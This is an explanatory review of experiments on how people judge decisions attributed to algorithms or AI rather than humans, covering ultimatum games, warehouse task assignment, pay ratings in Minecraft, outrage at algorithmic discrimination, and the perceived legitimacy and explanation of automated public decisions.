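Chugunova and Luhan found slightly lower ratings for an algorithm's decisions than for a human's. In other experiments, people put up with treatment from a machine that they would resent from a person. Some of the earliest used the ultimatum game, in which two players have a sum of money to split. The proposer offers the responder a share. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

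A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, because even $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. In practice, proposers most often offer about half the money, and responders reject offers of around 20% about half the time.

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that responders accepted small offers more readily from a chance device than from a person, so they were objecting to more than getting the smaller share. Responders also accept $4 out of $20 more readily when the proposer could not have offered more. Both findings suggest that people mind an unfair offer less when nobody chose to make it unfair.

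Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 responders as they played for $10 a round. Each responder met ten people beforehand, then played one round with each of them and ten with a computer. The experimenters had secretly fixed the human partners' offers to match the computer's, so the study tested only the effect of labeling a partner as human or computer.

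Everyone accepted the even splits. Responders rejected about 47% of $2 offers and 61% of $1 offers from people. The published test statistics imply that they rejected about 16% of $2 offers and 34% of $1 offers from the computer. The differences are large, but each percentage comes from only 38 responses, two per person.

Responders may also have seen no point in punishing a computer. Rejecting a person's $2 offer costs that person $8, but a computer has no money to lose. The scans suggest that feelings also played a part. The anterior insula, a brain region associated with negative emotions, was more active in response to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from the computer, and responders with a stronger response there rejected more of the unfair human offers. But this region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so the scans can't show that the responders were angry.

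Intent is only part of the explanation, since responders still turned down a third of the computer's $1 offers. In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) compared theories of why people reward or punish one another in such games. To fit the data, a theory had to account for both the players' intentions and how much each player received.

People are sometimes no more likely to accept an offer from a computer than from a person. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* reports an experiment with a third player, who received a share but had no say. Responders accepted 53% of offers from a computer and 52% from people. They rejected nearly all offers that were unfair to both them and the third player, whether a computer or a person made the offer.

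### The same task list from a terminal

In 2019 the online retailer Alibaba let researchers change how workers in one of its warehouses received their tasks. The workers, called pickers, collect about 20 items from the shelves using a list, then get another. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned half of the pickers to get their lists from a person and half to get them from a machine that apparently used an algorithm to choose them. The person was secretly following the same algorithm, according to Olin Blog, published by Washington University in St. Louis's business school.

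Over 15 days, pickers who used the machine rated the assignment process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They also worked 15.6–17.9% more efficiently. The lower figure adjusts for the pickers' demographics, the time of day and the workload, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. (Chugunova and Luhan give the gain as almost 20%, citing a 2020 version of the paper.) The experiment had only 50 workers, but Bai and colleagues got similar results in a second field experiment with different workers.

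Nobody received a worse list because of the algorithm, so this isn't direct evidence that people tolerate worse results. But Alibaba paid the pickers by the hour, so they apparently did more work for the same money.

It is also unclear whether the pickers liked the algorithm or disliked the manager. Before the experiment, they took printed lists from a pile on a table, so the human condition introduced someone who seemed to choose who got which list and might have had favourites. UCLA Anderson Review reports that efficiency rose most among pickers who were especially sensitive to fairness, which is consistent with either explanation. A third group that kept taking lists from the pile would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

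Tong and colleagues found the opposite effect on performance, which fell when employees believed their feedback came from an AI. This is possibly because feedback is about the individual, while lists of 20 items are much alike. A picker may want only equal treatment, which people expect a machine to provide.

### Lower pay in Minecraft

Dong and colleagues tested whether workers would tolerate less money. Their 382 workers played three ten-minute rounds of Minecraft, trying to make an iron pickaxe in each. After every round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and they earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. The workers had already rated themselves on the same scale, so the researchers could tell who got a lower rating than they expected.

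There were four kinds of manager:

- **Human:** a player who had done well in training.
- **Rule-based AI:** a system that rated workers by how quickly they progressed through the steps towards a pickaxe.
- **AI-advised human:** a player who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before choosing a rating.
- **Decision-tree AI:** a system trained on ratings that crowdworkers had given to videos of the game.

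| Who gave the rating | Beginner (0¢) | Intermediate (20¢) | Advanced (50¢) | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| AI-advised human | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| Workers themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢ (implied) |

The rule-based AI paid workers 40% less than human managers did, with no detectable drop in how fair workers thought their ratings were or how motivated they said they felt. Perceived fairness and reported motivation both fell under the decision-tree AI, which paid 60% less than human managers.

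Under human managers, workers rated lower than they had rated themselves felt unfairly treated. The gap in perceived fairness between workers rated above their own estimate and those rated below it was 1.30 under human managers (in the units of the regression), but only 0.61 under the rule-based AI. Workers who thought their rating was fair tended to feel more motivated in the next round, so a weaker sense of unfairness could also have protected their motivation.

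Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm as impersonal, so they are less likely to take a bad rating as a sign of disrespect. They support this with the results for workers whose human managers were advised by an AI. These workers were told only that their manager was a human player, and perceived unfairness again rose with disappointment.

That explanation does not easily account for the results with the decision-tree AI, which had the same robot avatar and "AI program" label as the rule-based AI. The researchers did not detect a flatter link with the decision-tree AI, so calling the manager an AI was not enough to produce the effect. Dong and colleagues say the larger pay cut, the way the system rated people, or both might explain the difference.

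Workers may also have lost less pay when the rule-based AI rated them lower than they expected. The AI gave the lowest rating, which meant no pay, only 11% of the time, compared with 23% for human managers. A worker who considered herself advanced would probably have been rated intermediate by the AI and still earned 20 cents. Workers whom a human rated below their own estimate were more likely to get nothing, so they had more reason to feel cheated. This difference could weaken the link even if people reacted to humans and AIs in the same way. The results for AI-advised humans don't rule this out, because their ratings also differed from the AI's.

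The lack of a detectable fall under the rule-based AI also doesn't show that there was none. For motivation, the estimated change was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. That interval includes a fall of 0.14, the estimate for the decision-tree AI, so the rule-based AI could have reduced motivation just as much without the experiment detecting it. For fairness, the estimated change was almost zero, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.33. That interval excludes a fall as large as the 0.41 estimated for the decision-tree AI, but it includes falls of up to 0.33.

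The 40% cut also applied only to bonuses. Every worker received a fixed $7.80, so the rule-based AI cost the average worker 33 cents over three rounds, or about 4% of their total pay. The workers were Minecraft players with an average age of 26, and 70% were men. They couldn't talk to one another, so they had no obvious way to learn that human managers paid more. Some may have tolerated the lower pay only because they didn't know about it, and workers who compare payslips might react differently.

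### Weaker outrage at discrimination

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, studied a more serious kind of mistreatment. In one experiment, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screener gave women lower ratings. Half read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and half that it was a self-learning algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm (d = 0.42).

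Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the human screener (59 versus 75). After the researchers controlled for this difference, outrage no longer depended on whether the screener was human.

The first 240 participants showed no statistically significant difference in outrage, so the team registered a plan to recruit more. It also ran five replications, covering race, age and gender discrimination, and found weaker outrage at the algorithm in all of them. The effects ranged from d = 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest is probably the best guide to the size of the effect, because it came from by far the largest replication, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

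To test whether perceived prejudice causes the outrage, Bigman and colleagues varied what they told people about an algorithm's programmers. When the programmers worked for a company known for being hostile to women, outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as for a human discriminator (5.85). When they worked for a company known for treating women well, outrage averaged 4.96. In a further experiment, describing the algorithm as more humanlike made people think it more prejudiced but left them no more outraged, which fits the theory less well.

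Later evidence on perceived motives is mixed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) concludes that people may underreact when algorithms discriminate and suggests, like Bigman's team, that people attribute less prejudice to machines. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both this paper and his team's earlier research, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups. If people sometimes see an algorithm as more sexist than a human, weaker outrage at machines can't be a general rule.

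Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the weaker outrage. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, the difference in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

Most participants were observers who had lost nothing. In the large UK sample, the difference in outrage between gender discrimination by an algorithm and by a person was clear among men but smaller and only borderline significant among women. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that people who could suffer from the discrimination may be less forgiving of an algorithm.

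Companies may not escape blame either. In another experiment, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that used an algorithm for screening than at one that used a person (24 against 11 out of 100). Learning about the discrimination increased their outrage less for the company with the algorithm, but the final levels did not differ significantly (65 and 60). When people judged two discriminating companies side by side, however, they were slightly less negative about the one with the algorithm (54 against 60).

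### How acceptance can remove a check

In the ultimatum game, the risk of rejection gives even a selfish proposer a reason to be fair. At the rejection rates in Sanfey and colleagues' experiment, a person who offered $2 would keep $8 about 53% of the time and earn $4.21 on average, less than the $5 from an even split. Responders would accept the same offer from a computer about 84% of the time, so the computer's owner would earn $6.74 on average, more than from an even split.

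This calculation depends on responders being just as tolerant if they knew a person was collecting the computer's share. They might not be, since knowing about hostile programmers made people as outraged at an algorithm as at a human. But employees who see only the software may not think about who benefits from it.

Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation" and want auditors to check whether AI managers suppress the reactions that normally limit exploitation. Their own AIs show how workers can be underpaid without anyone planning it. The researchers fitted the rule-based AI to human ratings, yet it almost never rated anyone as advanced. In a real firm, complaints are one way managers discover such faults, but workers who take a low rating calmly may never complain.

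Weaker outrage could also affect the law. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 out of 100 when a human had screened the applications and 49 when an algorithm had. The lower support may be reasonable, because this kind of lawsuit requires proof of intent. But it could also make the same pattern of rejections harder to punish when an algorithm produces it.

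Companies also get less credit when an algorithm does well. In the side-by-side comparison, participants rated a company with an unusually high share of women among its hires at 42 out of 100 when an algorithm was responsible and 51 when a human was. A company that uses AI may therefore have less to gain from making its decisions fair, as well as less to lose from leaving them unfair.

Bigman and colleagues do not call it irrational to be less outraged by a badly trained algorithm than by a sexist manager. The manager may mistreat women in other ways too, which is a good reason to be angrier at him. But the rejected applicant loses the job either way, and a single algorithm can reject far more people than one manager can. Anger also helps stop unfair practices by moving people to punish them and organise against them.

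In the bonus example, the employee with £2,000 might be less upset because software chose the amount, even if her manager had told the software to favour someone else. Her being less upset would not be good evidence that the split was fair. If the firm counted her reaction as approval of the AI, it would have even less reason to check the split.

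## When do citizens see a public decision by AI as legitimate?

Governments depend more than firms do on perceived legitimacy, the belief that whoever makes a decision is entitled to make it. An employee who dislikes how a firm sets bonuses can look for another job, but people have far less choice about who decides on their child's school place or a relative's parole. Political scientists divide perceived legitimacy into three parts.

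Suppose a council has £2 million to repair school buildings and lets an AI choose the schools. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected had a say, for example by electing the councillors who set the AI's priorities. Throughput legitimacy depends on how those priorities are turned into a decision, such as whether a head teacher can find out why her school ranked low and whether anyone answers her complaint. Output legitimacy depends on the result, such as whether the money goes to schools with leaking roofs. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt and others later added throughput.

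An AI might do well on one of these and badly on the others. If the AI found every leaking roof but used criteria that nobody had voted on or could explain, people could like the results and still think the council should not have used it.

### The EU budget

Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 members of a German online panel to judge how the European Union (EU) divides its annual budget between policy areas. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the budget. One randomly chosen group read that EU politicians decide the budget, as they do now, another that an AI decides it alone, and another that an AI proposes it and politicians pass it. The table shows how ratings of the two AI versions differed from ratings of politicians alone, in points on a five-point scale.

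| What respondents rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input: people like them could take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput: the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Output: the process could achieve the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Output: they accepted, agreed with and were satisfied with the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

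The AI scored lower than politicians on every measure, including output, where Starke and Lünich had expected it to score higher because people often think of computers as accurate and objective. On input, politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5, and the AI scored even lower. Giving politicians the final decision closed the gap on every measure except input.

Everyone saw the same pie chart, so the lower acceptance under AI is a label effect. The effect is much larger than in the German vaccine study, where similar questions produced almost no difference between a computer and a commission of experts. One possible reason, which neither experiment tested, is that voters never elected the commission, so they lost no say when a computer took over its job.

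Part of the gap may also be reluctance to change a familiar procedure, because respondents knew that the AI versions were only possibilities. But the AI-alone group rated the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5 on average, so many of them seem to have thought that politicians were still involved. They might have objected more strongly if they had believed that no politician took part. The panel members were volunteers, and 59% had a tertiary education, so the exact figures may not hold for Germans in general.

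### How much human control do people want?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, varied the amount of human control in smaller steps. They asked 1,598 Americans about three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which applicants a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each decision relied on a prediction, about violent crime, graduation or finding a job. Participants read about one of four procedures in all three settings:

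- **Human only:** officials analyse the case and decide.
- **Human with an algorithm:** officials see the algorithm's prediction, but always do their own analysis before deciding.
- **Mostly automated:** officials usually rely on the algorithm and only sometimes do their own analysis, though they keep the final say.
- **Fully automated:** the algorithm decides and nobody can overrule it.

They then rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 to 7, without learning what it had decided in any case.

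| Setting | Human only | Human with an algorithm | Mostly automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police patrols | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

People rated full automation lowest overall, but still above the scale's midpoint of 4. The largest overall gap, 0.56 points, is a little over a third of a standard deviation.

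The small overall difference between the human-only and mostly automated procedures was not statistically significant. School admissions were the exception, where the human-only procedure scored 0.29 points higher. A board made the human decisions there, whereas a single officer made them in the other two settings, so people may have been responding to the board.

For police patrols, people rated a human officer working alone no higher than an algorithm that nobody could overrule. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this is because people lost trust in the police after cases such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. People's reaction to an AI therefore depends partly on what they think of the officials it would replace.

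Participants expected the human with an algorithm to be the most accurate, which explains much of that procedure's advantage. But expected accuracy doesn't explain their dislike of full automation. They expected the algorithm alone to be about as accurate as the human alone (4.83 and 4.90 out of 7), yet rated it as less fair. Proving to people that an algorithm is accurate may therefore not be enough to make them accept it.

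The procedure people liked best saves no work, because an official still analyses every case. A government that wants to save money would prefer the mostly automated procedure, and these results suggest that it could switch without seeming much less fair. But the ratings don't show whether officials who only sometimes look at a case would catch the algorithm's mistakes. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as involving someone with both the competence and the authority to change an algorithm's output. An official who nearly always approves the output may meet that requirement but rarely use that competence or authority.

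*Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis based on a smaller experiment with 164 people in the Netherlands, also found that participants saw automated decisions by local government as less legitimate when no human oversaw them. Participants also saw the decisions as less legitimate when the task was complex.

### The cost of errors, data and importance

Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, measured how much different features of a government decision affect whether people see it as legitimate. Each respondent read 30 short descriptions of decisions and moved a slider to show how much they agreed that "this decision is legitimate", which the researchers scored from −100 to 100. 294 respondents read about decisions made by a computer program, and another 305 read about decisions made by a group of people. The descriptions varied at random in what the government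 was deciding, what data it used and how often its decisions were wrong.

| Change in the description | Effect when a program decided | Effect when people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate 10 percentage points higher | −10.8 | −14.8 |
| Data from people's online browsing, not data gathered for the decision | −8.3 | −22.8 |
| Health services instead of potholes | −13.3 | −12.0 |
| Parole instead of potholes | −13.6 | −9.8 |

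Errors mattered most. Raising a program's error rate from 10% to 50% lowered its score by about 43 points, three times as much as switching it from decisions about potholes to decisions about parole.

Waldman and Martin found that algorithmic decisions seem less legitimate as they become more important, but important decisions by people also got lower ratings. The extra penalty for using a program was only about 4 points for parole and 1 point for health services, so most of the effect has little to do with AI.

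Human decision-makers also lost more legitimacy than programs did for the same error rate. Dietvorst and colleagues found the reverse with forecasts, but their participants saw individual predictions fail, whereas Waldman and Martin's participants read the error rate as a percentage. People may forgive a machine more easily when they read its error rate than when they see it make a particular mistake.

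Respondents' views of decisions by people and by programs differed most when the decisions used browsing data. Waldman and Martin suggest that respondents may doubt that a person could make sense of so much varied information. People may also find it creepier when an official reads their browsing history than when a program does.

### What does a notice add?

The descriptions of the program's decisions also ended with a sentence about safeguards. The average rating was 8.9 when the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, −3.9 when it notified citizens that a program had decided, and −26.4 when it did neither. Decisions by people, with no safeguard mentioned, averaged −8.7.

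The gain of about 23 points from notifying citizens may reflect respondents' disapproval of secrecy rather than any legitimacy gained by disclosing AI authorship. Respondents always knew that a program had made the decision, but the descriptions varied in whether the government told its citizens. The description without a notice stated explicitly that the government did not tell them.

The same researchers got a less encouraging result for companies. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) conclude that notices and impact statements, which report an assessment of a system's effects, do not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. They ran nine surveys with more than 4,200 respondents in total, using the same slider for decisions such as choosing adverts or songs, removing videos, hiring staff and paying insurance claims.

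In the survey that varied only the type of decision and the safeguard, decisions with an impact assessment scored 6.6 points lower than those with a notice, and decisions with a professional overseer scored 6.5 points lower. Only the right to appeal to a review board did better than a notice, by 4.5 points. The notice itself probably didn't help. If each safeguard appeared equally often, decisions with a notice averaged about 21, compared with 25.5 in an earlier survey that mentioned no safeguards. The surveys had different respondents, so this small drop may not be real.

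The appeal helped mainly when the decision went against someone. It raised the average rating of decisions with bad outcomes from −4 to 18, but barely changed the rating of those with good outcomes, from 33 to 36. This roughly halved the gap between the two. When a decision was partly based on someone's race, an appeal made no significant difference overall and the average stayed below −30, which suggests people didn't think a fair hearing could make up for an unjust reason.

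*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports results more favourable to openness, from Finnish experiments on automated decisions in child protection services. The participants were 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Algorithmic transparency and human discretion both raised perceived legitimacy, and the effects were larger among administrators.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a notice and transparency give people different information. From a notice, people learn that a program made the decision, whereas algorithmic transparency usually lets them learn something about how the program works. A parent whose family is under investigation can do little if she knows only that software was involved, but if she knows what data it uses, she can point out a wrong address or a record that belongs to someone else. The setting may matter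 too, since people have more reason to want an explanation from an authority that can take away their children than from a music app.

None of these comparisons shows what happens when people first learn that an AI made a decision. If the authority tells them, they could think less of the decision because an AI made it, but more of the authority because it was honest. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare people who never learn who decided, people who learn it from the authority, and people who learn it from someone else, such as a journalist.

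### Reasons that fit the case

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested explanations of individual decisions. They recruited 4,250 participants to match the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read about three applications to public bodies. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother wanted a place at a bilingual nursery, and a student wanted to enter a master's programme. Participants then saw the authority's letter. Some letters had an official's signature, while others had no signature and stated that the decision was fully automated.

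The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the nursery case, some gave no reason for refusing the place, and some said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". Others explained the general rule of offering care close to home, depending on the nurseries' capacity. The most detailed letters added either that the nurseries the mother had chosen were full, or that she could have received an offer if she had considered ones further away.

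The table shows how much each reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Signed by an official | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and why this application failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

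When neither letter gave a reason, the automated letter scored 0.58 points lower than the one signed by a person. Explaining why the application failed raised the automated letter's rating by about twice that much, so it scored about 0.64 points higher than a signed letter with no explanation. An authority that has to choose between a human signature and a proper explanation would gain more acceptance from the explanation.

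Giving reasons specific to the individual case also reduced the gap between automated and signed letters to around 0.2 points. The gap stayed statistically significant for the nursery place, but not for the asylum seeker or the student. This fits the evidence that people resist AI when they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances. A letter that addresses the applicant's own case shows that the system has at least taken it into account.

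*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In the first of its two experiments, with 717 people, explaining the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation or both increased trust.

The German cases were unusually easy to explain. Most people could understand a short explanation like "The nurseries you chose are full" without knowing how an algorithm works, and it is hard to dispute. A decision that weighs hundreds of factors may have no honest explanation that short. Henning and Langenbach also point out that a truthful explanation could reveal grounds that the law doesn't allow.

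The sentence about regulations helped even though it contained nothing about the applicants' own cases, which is also a little worrying. An authority could use a stock phrase to make its decisions seem fairer without making them any easier to challenge.

Participants in Henning and Langenbach's study barely distinguished between throughput and output. They rated the fairness of the applicant's treatment and of the decision separately, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The three parts of legitimacy are useful for analysing a decision, but people reading a refusal letter may form one overall impression.

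### Losing a vote to people you can hear

Democracies also need losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen it with AI. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and hiring domestic workers before foreign ones. The researchers fixed the results so that every participant lost every vote.

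About half the participants first talked to an AI interviewer for around 45 minutes about their lives and views. Separately, about half saw an interactive map of other interviewees before learning the result. The map placed each person by an AI's prediction of how strongly they would support the proposal. Participants who saw the map had to open three profiles, which included recordings of people describing experiences that shaped their views. In one recording, a healthcare worker talked about staff shortages.

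The map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. It didn't change people's support for the proposals, so they trusted the result more while still disagreeing with it. The map's effects on people's willingness to comply (0.34) and their feeling that their input mattered (0.29) were smaller and less certain (p = 0.06 for both).

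The map raised trust much less among people who had taken part in the interview, by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so took losing harder. If so, giving people more of a say could make them harder to satisfy when they lose.

Hearing about other people's experiences may not have caused the gains. The researchers chose the profiles so that the map also showed most people opposing the participant's view, which made the result more believable. Participants who didn't see the map learned only the result and a brief justification, and one suspected that the process was rigged. Time spent listening to recordings and the number of profiles opened made little difference to most ratings, which also suggests that seeing the vote may have mattered more than hearing the stories. Testing a map that showed people's positions without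 their stories would help settle this.

The AI interviewed people and predicted their views. Participants were told that it also helped generate the proposals and that a majority vote made the decision. The experiment therefore offers a way to help people accept a loss, but it doesn't show whether the same map would make them accept a decision made by an AI.

### Which features help outside a single domain?

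Waldman and Martin found that a rise of 10 percentage points in a program's error rate lowered acceptance by 10 to 12 points for all five kinds of government decision they studied, including decisions about potholes and parole. Giving reasons about the individual case also raised acceptance in all three German settings, though by different amounts.

Human involvement increases legitimacy in most public settings, but the size of the effect depends on the decision. Compared with a notice, a professional overseer added 19 points to the legitimacy of parole decisions, 17 for police patrols, 13 for health services and 9 for school funding. For potholes it added about 2, which was not statistically significant. People seem to care more about having a human involved when a mistake could ruin someone's life.

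This may partly explain why an overseer didn't help companies, since choosing songs and adverts matters even less than filling potholes. The surveys also described the systems differently. Every government decision came with an error rate of at least 10%, so respondents could see why an overseer would be useful. The company survey mentioned no errors, and hiring someone to watch a system that apparently works may suggest that something is wrong with it.

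The evidence on appeals is narrower because it comes from one team's surveys about companies. Appeals could matter more in government, where people can't switch to a competitor, but a right to appeal might help little if people distrust the officials who hear the appeal.

Input legitimacy is the hardest to repair. Explanations and human review can improve the process and help people accept the result, but in the EU experiment people still felt they had less influence when politicians merely passed an AI's proposals. In Fulay and colleagues' study, the AI interview made participants feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation. But nothing they told the interviewer could have changed the result, because the researchers had already decided that the participants would lose.

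## Why does knowing the author change the judgement?

Knowing that an AI made a decision can make people more or less likely to accept it. In the ultimatum game, responders accepted small offers from a computer that they refused from people, probably partly because they doubted that the computer meant them harm.

The employee who got £2,000 of the bonus pool may doubt that an AI can judge sales staff well, or she may not know how it reached the figure. She may suspect that it ignored the three months she spent covering for a sick colleague. Or she may want a manager who can listen to her, make an exception and answer for the result.

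Each explanation predicts that something different would change her mind. If she doubts the AI's competence, a good track record should help. If she can't see how it decided, explaining the decision should help, even if the AI decides no better. If she fears that it ignored her circumstances, she should object less when the bonus depends only on sales, as the capability–personalization account also predicts. And if she wants a person to decide, she should prefer the manager even when the manager makes as many mistakes as the AI.

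### Low expectations or plain dislike?

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapts an economic model of gender discrimination to separate two reasons for marking down an AI's work. People may believe that AI is less able than humans, or they may dislike approving an AI's work however good it is. In simplified form, the model is:

gap in ratings = w × (expected human quality − expected AI quality) + extra dislike of AI

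Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to their prior opinion of the source. It shrinks as the work becomes easier to judge.

Suppose someone expects human answers to be worth 6 points and AI answers 5, and her dislike of AI lowers her rating by a further 0.2. If she can barely judge the answer, she might give her expectations a weight (w) of 0.8, and would rate the same answer 1.0 point lower when told that an AI wrote it. If she can check the answer easily, w might be 0.1 and the gap 0.3. Doubts about AI's ability therefore affect her rating less when work is easier to check, while the effect of dislike stays the same.

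Antoniou tested this on 349 people in the UK. Each person judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned 50p for every correct verdict. Some got questions meant to have clear answers, such as how a 24% tax would change the price of apples. Others got policy questions, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing shortage. Antoniou told some participants that the answers came from economists, told others that the same answers came from AI chatbots, and told the rest nothing about the source.

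The score was the number of answers people judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect, so it ran from −5 to 5. On policy questions, the score was 0.26 higher with the economists' label than with the AI label, and on the clearer questions it was 0.12 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment found no aversion to the AI label that either belief or dislike could explain. On the clearer questions, the score was about a point higher with either label than with none.

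The experiment was too small to rule out a modest aversion. Antoniou calculates that it had about a 52% chance of detecting a fairly small effect (d = 0.34). The comparison between the two kinds of question is also doubtful, because participants judged the policy answers more accurately than the supposedly clearer ones, by 1.18 answers out of five. If the policy answers were easier to judge, any aversion could have been attributed to the wrong cause.

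Participants also only checked answers, and no AI made any decisions about them. Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people hand a decision over and might regret it.

### Does it help to explain the decision?

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Opacity Increases Workplace Algorithm Aversion*, tested a case much like the bonus pool. They told 179 people in China that a company had just set its year-end bonuses using either an experienced manager's team or a reliable algorithm. People thought the algorithm's decision was less permissible (d = 0.41) and were less willing to use the algorithm for such decisions (d = 0.54).

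They also felt they understood the manager's decision better (5.44 out of 7) than the algorithm's (5.02). Statistically, this difference accounted for more than half of the gap in permissibility. But both descriptions said only that the decision-maker had considered "various factors", so nobody had learned more about the manager's method than about the algorithm's. People apparently assume they know how a manager thinks. People who disliked the decision may also have been less inclined to say they understood it.

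In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave 180 people a short or a long description of an algorithm that screened CVs. The long one listed the qualities the algorithm assessed, and people who read it rated the algorithm better on every measure (d between 0.53 and 0.62). But the long description also said that the algorithm had passed internal tests and could do the job perfectly, which may have reassured people about its competence. Nobody read about a human screener, so the experiment can't show whether explaining an algorithm makes people rate it as favourably as a human.

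People sometimes see AI as more transparent than a human decision-maker. *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* found that college students judged AI grading to be fairer than teachers' grading for this reason. A student who has often wondered how a teacher arrived at a mark may expect a program to follow clear criteria.

More detail can even put an AI at a disadvantage. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) told 213 students that they would record a video interview and that the best performers could get real job opportunities. Either an algorithm or human resources professionals would score the videos. Some students also read what the evaluator would look for, including past accomplishments, posture and tone of voice.

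The extra detail made the human evaluation seem fairer but not the algorithm's. Students who got no detail rated the two about equally fair, while those who got it rated the algorithm less fair than the human (d = 0.50). This seems to conflict with the German experiment on letters from public authorities, in which specific reasons helped automated decisions most. But those letters explained why a particular application had failed, whereas Newman and colleagues' students read a general list of criteria. The students may have doubted that an algorithm could interpret someone's posture or tone.

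### Treating people as numbers

Newman and colleagues argue that people object to algorithms because they expect algorithms to turn personal qualities into numbers and lose the context that gives those numbers meaning. In one of their experiments, 199 working adults read about a company that promoted or laid off half its staff. They rated the fairness of the process at 4.21 out of 7 when an algorithm chose the workers and 4.92 when managers did.

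Participants thought the algorithm and the managers gave equal attention to things like hours worked. But they thought the algorithm gave less attention to leadership skills, attitude and potential (4.53 out of 7, against 5.43 for the managers). They also guessed that the algorithm considered more factors in total, so they weren't simply assuming it was less thorough.

Giving the algorithm more context didn't remove the concern. In another experiment, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees recorded a video explaining the context behind their figures for the year. Either a manager or an algorithm then assessed both the figures and the video. Students still felt that the algorithm would reduce them to a number more than the manager would, and they rated its reviews as less fair (3.87 against 4.35).

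The effect was much smaller among people judging a possible change at their own employer. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 staff at a private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. They rated its fairness at 3.35 if an algorithm decided and 3.52 if an HR team did (d = 0.11). Ratings fell by more, from 3.58 to 3.30 (d = 0.18), when the process used measures such as hours and profitability but not qualities such as leadership, whether an algorithm or an HR team decided. An HR team that judges people only on such measures could therefore provoke much of the same resentment as an algorithm.

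If people object only because they think the algorithm lacks relevant information, their objection is a specific doubt about its competence. That doubt may be out of date, since today's AI systems can read an employee's account of a difficult year. But people may also feel that ignoring their circumstances is disrespectful, even when the result is accurate.

*What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this among people with recent experience of job interviews. Those interviewed by an AI rated how respectfully they were treated at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.61 for those interviewed by a human over Zoom. They also thought the AI interviews were more biased. The gap in respect remained after Chun and colleagues adjusted for perceived bias, but the gap in perceived bias disappeared when they adjusted for respect.

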